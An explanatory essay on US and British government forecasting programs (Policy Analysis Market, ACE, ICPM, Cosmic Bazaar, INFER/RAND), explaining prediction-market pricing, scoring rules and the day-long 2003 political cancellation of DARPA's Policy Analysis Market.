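# Why some government forecasting programs lasted and others were cancelled

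## The programs and how forecasts are collected and scored

Government forecasting programs ask many people to estimate the chance of a future event, such as a coup or a missile test. They combine the estimates into one probability and later check it against what happened. Since 2001 the United States and Britain have tried several such programs for national security. In July 2003 the US Defense Department cancelled one of them, a futures market on the Middle East, the morning after two senators attacked it and before anyone had placed a trade. Others ran for five or ten years without a comparable scandal.

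The cancelled program was the Policy Analysis Market, or PAM. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Defense Department, began paying for the work in 2001. According to the economist Robin Hanson, one of the market's designers, the plan in the summer of 2003 was for one hundred testers to start trading on September 1, each with $100 from the project, and for the public to join on January 1, 2004. But on July 29, DARPA announced in a news release, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), that it was withdrawing from the whole research program that included the market.

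Two more programs began in 2010, both backed by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which plays DARPA's role for the US intelligence agencies. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) was also a market, but it ran on the government's classified network, where only people with security clearances could trade. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) estimates that it took in about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding expired in 2020. The Aggregative Contingent Estimation program (ACE) was a research contest in which five teams of scholars recruited thousands of participants and competed to forecast world events most accurately. After two years one team was well ahead of the other four, and it went on forecasting until the program ended in 2015.

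The British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting site for civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies, in April 2020. Early questions covered a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the retreat of Arctic sea ice and the fall of covid rates, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the site had more than 1,000 forecasters by November 2021.

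In the United States, a forecasting platform open to the public has had three hosts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran it as Foretell. A University of Maryland laboratory relaunched it in February 2022 as INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). In February 2024 it moved to the policy research organization RAND, which renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND 2024).

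### How a market price becomes a probability

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date trades at $0.60. Someone who puts the chance of a test at 75% values the contract at $0.75, so they buy, expecting to gain 15 cents on each one. Someone who puts the chance at 40% sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and the price settles when the two balance. If it settles at $0.60, the market's estimate is roughly 60%.

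The "roughly" matters most when few people trade. In the classic design, traders deal only with one another, by posting offers to buy and sell. A question that attracts five people may go weeks without a deal, and its last price goes stale. Hanson proposed a remedy, an automated market maker: software that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. For a contract that pays $100, it sets the price of "yes" by this rule:

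price of "yes" = 100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders have bought so far, and b is a constant that sets how much buying it takes to move the price. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes markets from the ACE contest in which b was 250. Buying 100 "yes" shares on a new question in those markets raised the price from $50 to $59.87, and so raised the implied probability from 50% to about 60%.

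The same researchers randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to markets with or without a market maker, on 147 questions. The markets with a market maker produced more accurate forecasts, and their advantage looked largest on questions with little trading. This matters for governments because a market open only to people with clearances has a limited pool of traders.

PAM's designers planned to use real dollars, with each bet capped at a few tens of dollars. The ICPM and the ACE markets used play money, meaning points with no cash value. An ACE trader began with 10,000 play dollars and could win a place on a public list of the top fifty. Prices work the same way with play money, because a contract still pays either 100 or nothing, but traders are motivated by rank and pride. They cannot back a strong belief with personal wealth, although traders who have done well hold more points and can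 move prices further.

Samotin and colleagues explain that ICPM participants traded in points rather than money to avoid conflicts of interest. With real money, an intelligence officer could have had a financial stake in whether a coup happened.

Whether play money reduces accuracy is less settled. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a real-money site, TradeSports, with a play-money site, NewsFutures, over a season of American football and found no significant difference in accuracy. But *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found real-money markets significantly more accurate for events outside sport, a result more relevant to coups and treaties. Play money probably reduces accuracy somewhat on political questions. The ICPM's sponsors accepted that risk in exchange for not having intelligence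 officers bet cash on world events.

### How a prediction poll works

In a prediction poll, each participant enters a probability instead of trading, and can revise it as news arrives. An algorithm then combines the entries. The simplest method is to average them, so answers of 40% and 10% produce a forecast of 25%.

The Good Judgment Project, the team that won the ACE contest, went well beyond averaging. Its algorithm discarded older forecasts, on the ground that they missed recent news. It also weighted people by their record, so that in the ordinary teams the most accurate forecaster counted about sixteen times as much as the median one. Then it pushed the combined probability, p, away from 50%:

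adjusted probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

When *a* is 1.5, the value the team used for its ordinary forecasters in the last season, a combined forecast of 70% becomes 78%. The usual justification for this adjustment is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and so stays cautious. When many of them lean the same way on partly different evidence, the group has grounds for more confidence than any one member.

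### Resolution and scoring

Someone has to decide how a question came out before anyone can score the forecasts. Forecasters call this decision the resolution, and a good program sets the criteria for it in advance. The criteria have to specify which source decides the outcome and when the deadline falls. For example, the criteria for "Will North Korea test a nuclear weapon by December 31?" should cover the case where seismologists detect a blast and the North Korean government says nothing.

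Judging outcomes can also be expensive. PAM's designers first meant to cover instability around the world, but Hanson recalls that they cut back to the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged a high price for judging how much instability each country had actually seen. In ACE, the teams sent their forecasts every day to an independent evaluator, which scored them. In the archive that RAND has left online, 298 of the 409 published questions were scored. Some of the rest were presumably still open when the platform closed.

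The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which came from weather forecasting, according to the official case study *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

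Because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance is 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. If she exaggerates to 100%, she scores 0 when she is right and 1 when she is wrong, for an expected score of 0.30. If she reports 50%, she scores 0.25 whatever happens.

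ACE used a version of the score that adds the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and every figure above doubles. The 70% forecast scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. The Good Judgment Project also scored each forecaster on every day a question stayed open and averaged those scores, so a forecaster who reached the right answer in the first week did better than one who reached it the night before the deadline.

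*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events, some in classic prediction markets and some in polls. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll answers. But after the researchers applied weighting and similar adjustments to the polls, those in which people worked in teams were more accurate than the market.

Atanasov and colleagues later compared team polls with markets that used an automated market maker, and the gap shrank to a statistical tie. Among ordinary forecasters, the polls scored 0.203 and the markets 0.215. The choice of forecasters mattered more than the format. Crowds of forecasters who had placed in the top 2% in an earlier season were less than a third the size but had about a fifth less error overall, and they did better in both formats. A sponsor that cares only about accuracy therefore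 has no strong reason to prefer a market. A poll is also harder to describe as gambling because it has no contracts or winnings.

A Brier score combines several qualities, one of which is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts, so that those she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a particular government will fall within a year, and 20 of the governments do. A forecaster who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which governments are in danger. Her Brier score, in the simple version, is 0.16. A second forecaster gives 80% to 20 governments, of which 16 fall, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 fall. She is just as well calibrated, but her forecasts also distinguish the governments likely to fall from those likely to survive, and her score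 is 0.07.

A single question can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If she gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she may have made no mistake, because a well-calibrated forecaster should see that result three times in ten. A program therefore needs dozens of resolved questions before its record is a useful measure of calibration, and ACE had 482 over four seasons.

### Four ways to end

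Every American program described here has ended, in at least four different ways.

| Program | Dates | Format | Sponsor or host | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market | 2001–2003; never opened | Real-money market | DARPA | Cancelled under attack |
| ACE | 2010–2015 | Polls and play-money markets | IARPA | Finished on schedule |
| ICPM | 2010–2020 | Play-money market | IARPA and the Director of National Intelligence's office | Funding lapsed for want of an owner |
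| Cosmic Bazaar | From April 2020 | Poll | British government | In operation in February 2023 |
| Foretell, INFER, RAND Forecasting Initiative | INFER from 2022; RAND from 2024; closed by August 2026 | Poll | Georgetown, then Maryland, then RAND | Closed by its host |

Only PAM ended because politicians attacked it. ACE was a research contest that ended after running its four seasons and producing a winner, so it should not be counted as a failure. Whether anyone used its results is a separate question.

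The ICPM's ending is harder to see from outside because a program's funding can end without a public announcement. No operating office would permanently take over the market from the researchers, and its funding ended in 2020. In June 2022, the table of programs that Ciocca and colleagues compiled still showed no shutdown year for the ICPM, but four months later Samotin and colleagues dated the end of its funding to 2020. Michael Horowitz is an author of both papers.

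RAND's platform closed quickly by comparison. In May 2025, RAND (2025) still described the initiative as aiming to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions, but by August 2026 the site was a read-only archive. The names Foretell and INFER also disappeared, but a new host took over the platform each time, so whether those programs "ended" depends partly on what counts as ending.

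Cosmic Bazaar, which fits none of the four descriptions, was running in February 2023, when INFER (2023) announced that the two platforms would ask their forecasters identical questions and compare the answers. Cosmic Bazaar then had 2,000 forecasters from 41 British government departments and several allied countries. It belonged to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a government post in the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes most of the assessments that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee considers.

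## How the Policy Analysis Market was designed to work

The idea for the Policy Analysis Market came from outside the Defense Department. In 2000 Michael Foster, who ran the National Science Foundation's research program on quantum computing, persuaded DARPA to pay for research on prediction markets. The early evidence was encouraging. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) reports that the Iowa Electronic Market, a small market on elections, had been more accurate than the major polls 451 times out of 596. A market inside Hewlett-Packard had beaten the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight.

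DARPA wanted to know whether markets would do as well on military questions. In May 2001 it asked small businesses for proposals, and by December it had chosen two. Neoteric Technologies, of Huntsville, Alabama, worked with professors at the University of Iowa. Net Exchange, a San Diego firm founded by the Caltech economist John Ledyard, brought in Hanson and David Porter of George Mason University. Net Exchange specialized in combinatorial markets, in which people trade packages of items. Its founders had built their first one in 1992 to help NASA divide resources on the Cassini mission to Saturn. The firm's president, Charles Polk, named its project the Policy Analysis Market.

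### What DARPA paid

DARPA first planned to give two firms, Net Exchange and Neoteric, $100,000 each for six months and then give one of them $750,000 for two more years, according to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. More money became available, so DARPA kept both. Net Exchange received $194,750 for the first phase and $425,000 for the second, according to Inknowvation's award record, *Electronic Market-Based Decision Support*. The first figure probably includes a grant of about $100,000 to cover the gap between phases. Inknowvation's *Prediction Markets as a Decision Support Tool* lists a total of $478,584 for Neoteric. In the summer of 2003, DARPA also gave about half a dozen other teams $100,000 each for related research, which brings the total for all teams to roughly $1.7 million.

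The $8 million that many news reports mentioned was money Foster had requested, but not received, to expand the wider research program, FutureMAP, over the next few years. *darpa designing terror market* (2003) cites an Associated Press report that split the sum into $3 million for the next year and $5 million for the year after. That split is probably why the news site SpaceWar called PAM a three-million-dollar program. The magazine Reason took the whole $8 million as the cost of setting up the market.

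Another magazine, Euromoney, put the spending at $600,000, which is close to Net Exchange's full award. But Hanson estimates that the firm had spent only about two-thirds of its second-phase money when the project ended. By that estimate, PAM itself cost about $480,000.

### What people would have traded

PAM would have covered Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. *The Policy Analysis Market*, a two-page plan by Polk, Hanson and colleagues from June 2003, lists five contracts for each country, on its economic health, its civil stability, the disposition of its military, its economic involvement with the United States, and its military involvement with the United States. Each contract would have covered one quarter of a year, and traders could have bet up to a year ahead. Five more contracts would have covered US share prices, US economic output, world trade,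 deaths from terrorism and US military deaths.

Traders could also propose yes-or-no questions about particular events, which the market's operators would approve or reject. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) gives the example of whether the United States would recognize Palestine in the first quarter of 2005. The examples that caused the outcry were of this type and appeared on a sample screen on PAM's website.

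Most of these contracts needed a judge because they covered things like civil stability in Syria, which has no agreed figure to settle at, as oil has its market price. Net Exchange therefore hired the Economist Intelligence Unit, which sells analysis of countries to businesses and governments, to collect the data and decide what each contract was worth when it matured. The unit would have had to repeat that work for every country each quarter, which helps explain the high fee that confined the market to one region. The designers presumably chose the Middle East because of the war in Iraq.

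The designers cared most about letting people bet on combinations of events. They wanted traders to estimate, for example, how moving US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, how that would affect neighboring countries, and how all of this would affect oil prices. Traders can't express such estimates in a market that only prices each event separately.

Looney reproduces an example from PAM's website involving two events, the overthrow of Jordan's monarchy and the Iraqi regime's survival through a month of fighting. Each price below is for a contract that pays $1.

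| | Iraqi regime lasts a month | Iraqi regime does not last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy survives | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

A market on Jordan alone would show only the 35% chance that the monarchy falls. The combined prices show that this chance depends heavily on Iraq. It is 60% (0.30 / 0.50) if the Iraqi regime lasts the month and 10% (0.05 / 0.50) if it doesn't.

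An expert on Jordan could bet on that 60% without taking any view on Iraq. If she thinks it is too low, she buys one share of "regime lasts and monarchy falls" for $0.30 and sells 0.6 of a share of "regime lasts" for the same amount. If the regime doesn't last, neither contract pays and she breaks even. If it lasts and the monarchy falls, she gains $0.40, and if it lasts and the monarchy survives, she loses $0.60. She expects a profit only if she thinks the monarchy has more than a 60% chance of falling if the regime lasts.

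Officials would have needed to read such prices carefully. Suppose the market had shown that unrest in Saudi Arabia was more likely if US troops left. Traders might have expected the withdrawal to cause unrest, or they might have expected growing unrest to drive the troops out. Either belief could have produced the same price, though a president would have needed different advice in each case.

### The combinatorial market maker

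Hanson recalls that the plan required about a hundred basic markets. A hundred yes-or-no questions have 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible combinations of answers, so two traders would rarely want opposite sides of the same combination at the same time. Polk and colleagues expected trading to be thin even with 10,000 traders.

Hanson's paper on the design gives two reasons why an ordinary market fails in these conditions. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they lack that information, nobody will trade with her, so the market price never reflects what she knows. Traders who care only about money should also be wary of betting against each other at all, because each can win only what another loses.

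Robin Hanson based his solution on scoring rules, the family of formulas that includes the Brier score. In what he called a market scoring rule, anyone can change the current probability, one person at a time. Each person is paid the score of their new probability minus the score of the one it replaced. In effect, each person pays off the one before, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the first and last forecasts.

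When the score is logarithmic, this arrangement works just like the automated market maker described earlier. Its pricing formula follows from a cost function:

C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … )

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the numbers of shares that traders hold in each outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. A trader pays C after her purchase minus C before it. Hanson first set out the rule in terms of prices. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) credits the cost-function version to Chen and Pennock.

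For example, if b is 100 and a winning share pays $1, a market on a yes-or-no question starts with both prices at $0.50 and C at 100 × ln 2, or $69.31. A trader who thinks the true chance of "yes" is 70% buys "yes" shares until their price reaches $0.70. That takes about 84.7 shares and raises C to $120.40, so she pays about $51. If the event happens, her shares pay $84.73, a profit of about $34; otherwise, she loses the $51.

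She expects that trade to earn her 0.7 × $33.65 − 0.3 × $51.08, or about $8.23. Her expected profit would have been $6.07 if she had stopped at 60%, and $5.41 if she had gone to 80%. She does best by moving the price to the probability she believes, even if nobody else ever trades on the question.

The operator pays for this, and *LOPMM* (2026), a later paper on market makers of this kind, gives the operator's loss as b × ln(closing price / opening price), where both prices are for the outcome that occurred. The loss doesn't depend on how many people traded or in what order. In the example, it is largest if traders push "yes" almost to $1 and the event then happens, but it can't exceed 100 × ln 2, or about $69.

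*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the operator's greatest possible loss as b × ln n for a market that has n outcomes and opens with no shares sold. A hundred yes-or-no questions have 2^100 joint outcomes, and the logarithm of 2^100 is 100 times the logarithm of 2. If b is 100, the operator can therefore lose at most $6,931, whether people can bet on every combination or only in a hundred separate markets with the same b. Offering every combination requires much more computation, and Net Exchange was spending most of its second-phase money on a version of the software that could handle a large market.

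Looney saw little reason to assume that the theory behind PAM, the theory of efficient markets, would extend to a market like this one. Economists had developed it to explain American share prices, which are set by millions of experienced traders. The market maker partly answers this objection, since it always offers a price and rewards even a single expert for correcting it, but it can't help if no expert trades.

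### Tests with students

The first test came at the end of the first phase, when about a dozen students traded for real money over a few days in a complex simulation. They used a combinatorial market similar to those Net Exchange had built before. They made only about a dozen trades in total, which Hanson calls "a serious failure".

The team then ran laboratory experiments at Caltech, again with students, to compare three designs. In the first, people traded on single events, as in existing prediction markets. The second, a combinatorial call market, collected offers and searched for sets it could match. The third was Hanson's combinatorial market maker, which nobody had built before.

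*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (2009), the published account, describes a version with six subjects and eight yes-or-no variables. Different subjects had different information about the variables, some of which were related. Eight variables have 256 joint outcomes, and because the probabilities must add up to 100%, 255 of the prices are independent. The six subjects could set them all in five minutes because a single bet moves many prices at once and the software keeps them consistent.

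Both combinatorial designs did better than the market in single events, and the market maker was the most accurate. The team made it PAM's only trading mechanism. The result was good evidence that the software could combine information scattered among very few people, which the first test had failed to do. It was much weaker evidence that PAM could forecast events in the Middle East, because the experimenters had made sure that their subjects held useful information, and a real market would have had to attract people who did.

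### The subsidy and the choice of a public market

The market maker loses money to well-informed traders on average, so the team budgeted $50,000 for its losses. Hanson says this is why each bet was limited to a few tens of dollars. But the pricing rule already caps the total loss, whatever the size of the bets, so the limit presumably served to spread the subsidy among many traders. Looney quotes a limit of $100 per bet, which may come from an earlier plan or from confusion with the $100 that each tester was to receive.

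To estimate roughly how much influence one trader would have had, suppose the designers had divided the $50,000 evenly among a hundred yes-or-no markets. Each could then lose up to $500, which makes b about 721. A $30 bet would move a price from 50% to about 52%, and reaching 70% would take about a dozen such bets in the same direction. The market could work with few traders, but it needed more than a handful before its prices would reflect much information.

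The designers worried about attracting enough people. According to Hanson, they decided against running markets inside government agencies for two reasons. The first was that a bet between agencies is a transfer of money that depends on an event, and the team ran into legal problems with such transfers. The second was that no single agency was strongly interested in working with them. By the summer of 2003, PAM was therefore a public website with a research sponsor but no operating agency that had asked for it.

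Net Exchange hoped to recruit academics, journalists, policy researchers and officials. Some of the people it most wanted might have been reluctant to be seen betting on the region, so a bank would have held all the traders' money, and only the bank would have known who they were. The public could have watched a simplified version of the screen.

DARPA's web page on the wider program, *FutureMap*, listed among the open problems the need for compensation for participants that was "ethically and legally satisfactory to all sectors involved". Under "Planned Accomplishments", DARPA wrote only "TBD".

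### The launch plan

PAM never opened, though many accounts say or imply that it did. The confusion goes back to the senators who attacked it. Their press release of July 28, 2003, reproduced in part by the news site Scoop, said that the market "has already gone online", and Internet News' *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme* repeated the claim. Only a website describing the market had gone online. Euromoney called PAM one of the most short-lived trading venues ever, and Route Fifty's *Terrorism futures market gets second lease on life* (2003) reported that the protests had led to its "being shut down within 24 hours".

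Accounts of when it was supposed to open also differ.

| Account | Planned dates | Number of traders |
|---|---|---|
| Polk and colleagues | Registration in July 2003, trading in September | System designed for 10,000 |
| Looney | Trading from October 1, 2003 | 1,000 at first, at least 10,000 by January 1, 2004 |
| Senators' press release | "Beta test" on August 1, 2003 | Not given |
| Reason | Not given | 10,000 by October 2003 |
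| Hanson | Registration of testers on August 1, 2003; their trading from September 1; public trading from January 1, 2004 | 100 testers at first |

Most of the differences between the accounts come from confusing separate steps. Testers could begin to sign up on August 1, but the senators' release gave that date as the start of a test. The system was built for 10,000 participants, and the team hoped to reach that number by January, but Reason magazine gave the date as October.

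The remaining gap, between 1,000 traders in October and 100 testers in September, is probably due to a change of plan. That summer the Senate had voted to end all funding for the DARPA office that ran FutureMAP, because of privacy concerns about another of its projects, but the House had not. Hanson says the team planned a small start because of this uncertainty. Looney's account draws on PAM's website, which may still have described the earlier, larger launch. Hanson's dates are therefore the best guide to what the team intended at the end of July.

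It is less clear how long the market would have run. Polk and colleagues wrote that they had funding until March 31, 2005, but the award record lists the end of the second phase as March 11, 2004, ten weeks after the public was due to join. By then only the contracts for the last quarter of 2003 would have matured, and only the hundred testers would have traded them.

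## How the market was cancelled within a day

The market was in a weak position well before the senators attacked it, mostly because of the DARPA office it belonged to. In 2002 the agency moved FutureMAP into its new Information Awareness Office, led by John Poindexter, a retired admiral whom Hanson says he never met. Poindexter had been President Reagan's national security adviser when the administration sold arms to Iran and illegally passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. A jury convicted him of lying to Congress, though a court later overturned the conviction.

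The office existed mainly for another project, Total Information Awareness, which was meant to find terrorists by searching public and private databases for suspicious patterns. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, started it soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In a 2007 interview published in DARPA's *Dr. Tony Tether*, he recalled taking Poindexter to brief an under secretary of defense before going ahead, and expecting some sensitivity, more about Poindexter than about the program.

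The program turned out to be just as sensitive. Critics feared that the government would search the records of ordinary Americans, and early in 2003 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, won bipartisan support for an amendment that barred the Defense Department from deploying the technology without Congress's approval. The department changed "Total" in the name to "Terrorism". Tether says he explained the project in person to more than 50 senators and at least a hundred congressmen. Many accepted that DARPA meant no harm but still expected somebody to use the tools on Americans one day, and his only answer was that Congress could make that illegal. At one point Newt Gingrich, the former House speaker, brought a warning from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that Tether was "getting close" to losing his job.

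This fight led the Senate to vote that summer to end the office's funding. The House had not agreed, so negotiators from the two chambers would have to settle the matter in the fall. If the Senate had prevailed, the market would have lost its funding even if nobody in Congress had seen its website.

The Defense Department had also described FutureMAP to Congress in a way that made it sound like betting on terrorism. Its May 20, 2003, report on Poindexter's office used a bioweapons attack on Israel as the example. Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* quotes the passage, which describes one contract that pays $1 if an attack takes place and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. PAM's designers had not listed such a contract, although a trader could have proposed one.

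### Monday, July 28

Charles Polk of Net Exchange had created PAM's website and had put what Hanson calls "colorful examples" in the faint background of a sample trading screen. They included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, a North Korean missile attack and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Registration was to open that Friday.

On Monday Wyden and Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, held a press conference about the site. Internet News places it late in the day, but Dorgan told the Senate that day that it had happened "this morning", according to the Congressional Record's *DARPA and the Futures Market* (2003). In his speech he read out the examples and said he had first taken the site for a spoof from the satirical newspaper The Onion. He said that if DARPA didn't stop, he and Wyden would try to end the program through the appropriations process.

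The two senators also wrote to Poindexter, calling the market a terrorism betting parlor and demanding that he end it. Much of what they knew came from the website and the May report. Roll Call observed that they didn't really know what the project was about. They couldn't say, for example, whether federal commodity regulators would oversee it or state gambling laws would apply.

According to Dorgan, the Defense Department took the page with the examples offline within a couple of hours. The rest of the site stayed up.

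DARPA put out a statement on Monday, although Hanson writes that it "said nothing" between the press conference and the cancellation. The Los Angeles Times' *Trading on the Future of Terror* quotes the statement at some length, and it was a weak defense. The agency wrote that it was looking for ways to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks" with futures markets, and that such markets often did better than experts. It also called the market a small research program with major uncertainties, such as whether enemies could manipulate it. It did not explain that most of the planned contracts concerned things like economic growth and civil stability. A reader who knew only this statement would have concluded that the senators had described the project correctly.

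The newspaper reported that Poindexter and other senior DARPA officials could not be reached that day. A spokesman told Roll Call that the agency was still working on its answer to the senators' letter.

### Tuesday, July 29

The next morning the story was on the front page of the New York Times, under a headline about a futures market on terror attacks. Tom Daschle, the Senate's Democratic leader, took the article to the Senate floor and asked the administration to renounce the plan and apologize to the families of September 11 victims. The Congressional Record's *Trading in Death* (2003) shows him reading from enlarged copies of the sample screen, which listed the overthrow of Jordan's king at a made-up price of 23 cents. He took the number 2,333, which was presumably a made-up trading volume, to be the number of investors the Pentagon expected.

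Another Democrat, Richard Durbin of Illinois, asked whether this was the same John Poindexter who had been involved in Iran-Contra and had proposed gathering Americans' medical and financial records. Daschle said it was. The exchange took only a few minutes, but it linked the market to two older scandals unrelated to forecasting.

Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, said he first learned of the market from the newspaper that morning, on his way to a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on the cost of rebuilding Iraq (The Washington Times, 2003). The hearing, which opened at 9:33, was already going badly for him. Joseph Biden asked when the administration would start being honest about the war's cost, and Lincoln Chafee, a Republican, accused it of shifting its reasons for the invasion (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 108-255*). Wolfowitz had little to gain by defending a small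 research project he had just learned about.

He told the committee that he shared its shock, that he would find out how this had happened, and that the program was being terminated. He said DARPA was "brilliantly imaginative", but maybe it had gotten too imaginative here. He smiled as he said it, and Senator Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, told him that the program was no laughing matter. KSL quotes her as saying that there was "something very sick about it" and that he ought to end the careers of whoever had thought it up.

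Meanwhile John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, had telephoned Tether. Warner interrupted a hearing on two military nominations to announce that he and Tether had "mutually agreed that this thing should be stopped," as CNN Money's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003) quotes him. He added that his committee would recommend that Rumsfeld not spend money on it.

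Warner was also the only senator in these accounts to say anything favorable about the market that day. He told Carl Levin, the committee's senior Democrat, that nobody had tried to keep it secret and that it was modeled on a successful program at a leading think tank. But he did not suggest keeping it, and he later said that DARPA hadn't thought through the full ramifications.

Other senior Republicans also opposed the market. Bill Frist, the majority leader, wrote to Warner and the chairman of the Appropriations Committee that he could not conceive of any reason for the government to be involved in it, and asked them to keep all money for it out of the final spending bills. Pat Roberts, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, called it absurd. Two Democrats had begun the attack, but by Tuesday the Senate leaders of both parties had joined it, so the administration could not have treated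 it as a partisan dispute.

Wyden and Dorgan were celebrating when they spoke to reporters again after their party's policy lunch. Little more than a day had passed since their first press conference.

### Who ordered the cancellation

Tether, DARPA's director, formally cancelled the market. DARPA announced in a news release that he had withdrawn the agency from FutureMAP and that it would end the related small-business contracts "for convenience", the legal term for stopping a contract when the contractor has done nothing wrong. A Pentagon spokesman, Lawrence Di Rita, also told reporters that "the director has determined" that the program probably didn't deserve further support.

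Hanson instead credits the announcement to the secretary of defense. He may have been thinking of Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary, who told the Foreign Relations Committee that the program was ending. Wolfowitz may have been passing on someone else's decision or making his own. He also told the senators that he didn't know who had set up the program or whether Poindexter was responsible, so he can't have looked into it closely. These records contain no order from Rumsfeld, but he sometimes sent Tether messages through intermediaries such as Gingrich, and a private instruction would have left little trace.

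Tether most likely made the decision under heavy pressure, during or just before his call with Warner. Warner's committee authorized the Defense Department's programs, and Tether needed its goodwill for programs much larger than the market. According to Warner, Tether and Poindexter had both personally reviewed the market, so Tether knew what he was giving up.

Tether attributed the decision to "daunting technical and market challenges". He questioned whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the market to stop attacks, and whether adversaries could manipulate it. On Monday, DARPA had named the same two questions as the program's chief uncertainties in a statement that still defended the research. Neither question had become harder to answer overnight, and Tether acknowledged that he had reconsidered them "in light of the recent concerns".

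He seems to have hoped that giving up the market would protect the rest of Poindexter's work. The release ended with a plea for more research into information technology that could predict terrorist acts, and Total Information Awareness was research of that kind.

### What nobody asked

According to Hanson, nobody in Congress asked in those hours whether the accusations were correct or whether the project could drop its most offensive parts. He can speak only for what reached him and his colleagues, and he wasn't on the call between Warner and Tether, but the other accounts fit his. The Sun Journal reported that the senators told reporters they had only vague information about FutureMAP. None of them seems to have asked for more before calling for it to end.

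In a press report reposted by Indymedia UK (2003), several people involved in the project said that critics had distorted the market's purpose and that top Pentagon officials, unprepared to explain it, had abandoned it too quickly. The complaint about the Pentagon seems right. The Defense Department had described FutureMAP to Congress in May, but when the senators attacked the program, the deputy secretary of defense had never heard of it. DARPA's statement then repeated the framing that had damaged it.

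In Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003), Hanson blames the market's cancellation on "unfortunate examples" on the website, which some senators spun into betting on terrorism. The examples did make the headlines, but the attack grew after the department removed them on Monday. On Tuesday Dorgan also complained that people could have bet on how many American soldiers would die, at a time when soldiers were dying in Iraq every day. PAM's designers did plan a contract on US military deaths, and it was central to the design, so to satisfy him they would have had to change the market itself as well as its advertising.

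### The senators' case

Wyden and Dorgan's moral objection got most of the attention, but they had publicized the story as part of a campaign against waste. In *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), a press release his office issued that Tuesday, Wyden contrasted the $8 million request with the need for money in Oregon's schools and fire and police departments. Dorgan considered the spending useless as well as offensive. He thought the Pentagon wanted to replace real intelligence work with internet betting, and he said so again in an August letter to the editor, *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market* (2003), after two economists had publicly regretted the cancellation.

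The senators were entitled to ask what the $8 million would buy, even though it was a tiny sum for the Pentagon and DARPA never planned to replace intelligence work. DARPA listed no planned accomplishments on its FutureMAP web page, and in its statement on Monday it gave no example of a decision that the market would improve.

They also complained that nobody had told them about the market. "I didn't know about this program. Senator Wyden didn't know about it", Dorgan said at Tuesday's news conference (Federal Document Clearing House, *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon*, 2003). Dorgan thought the program was cancelled only because "it was disinfected by sunlight". Wyden had met defense officials several times about Total Information Awareness but got no specific information about the market. On June 24 he had sent the head of Total Information Awareness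 a detailed letter about privacy, and five weeks later he was still waiting for an answer.

Wyden also objected that the market was about to start signing up traders without Congress's approval, which his amendment required before the department deployed technology from Poindexter's office. He conceded that there might be a loophole, since a private contractor would run the site, but he thought opening the site would violate the spirit of the law.

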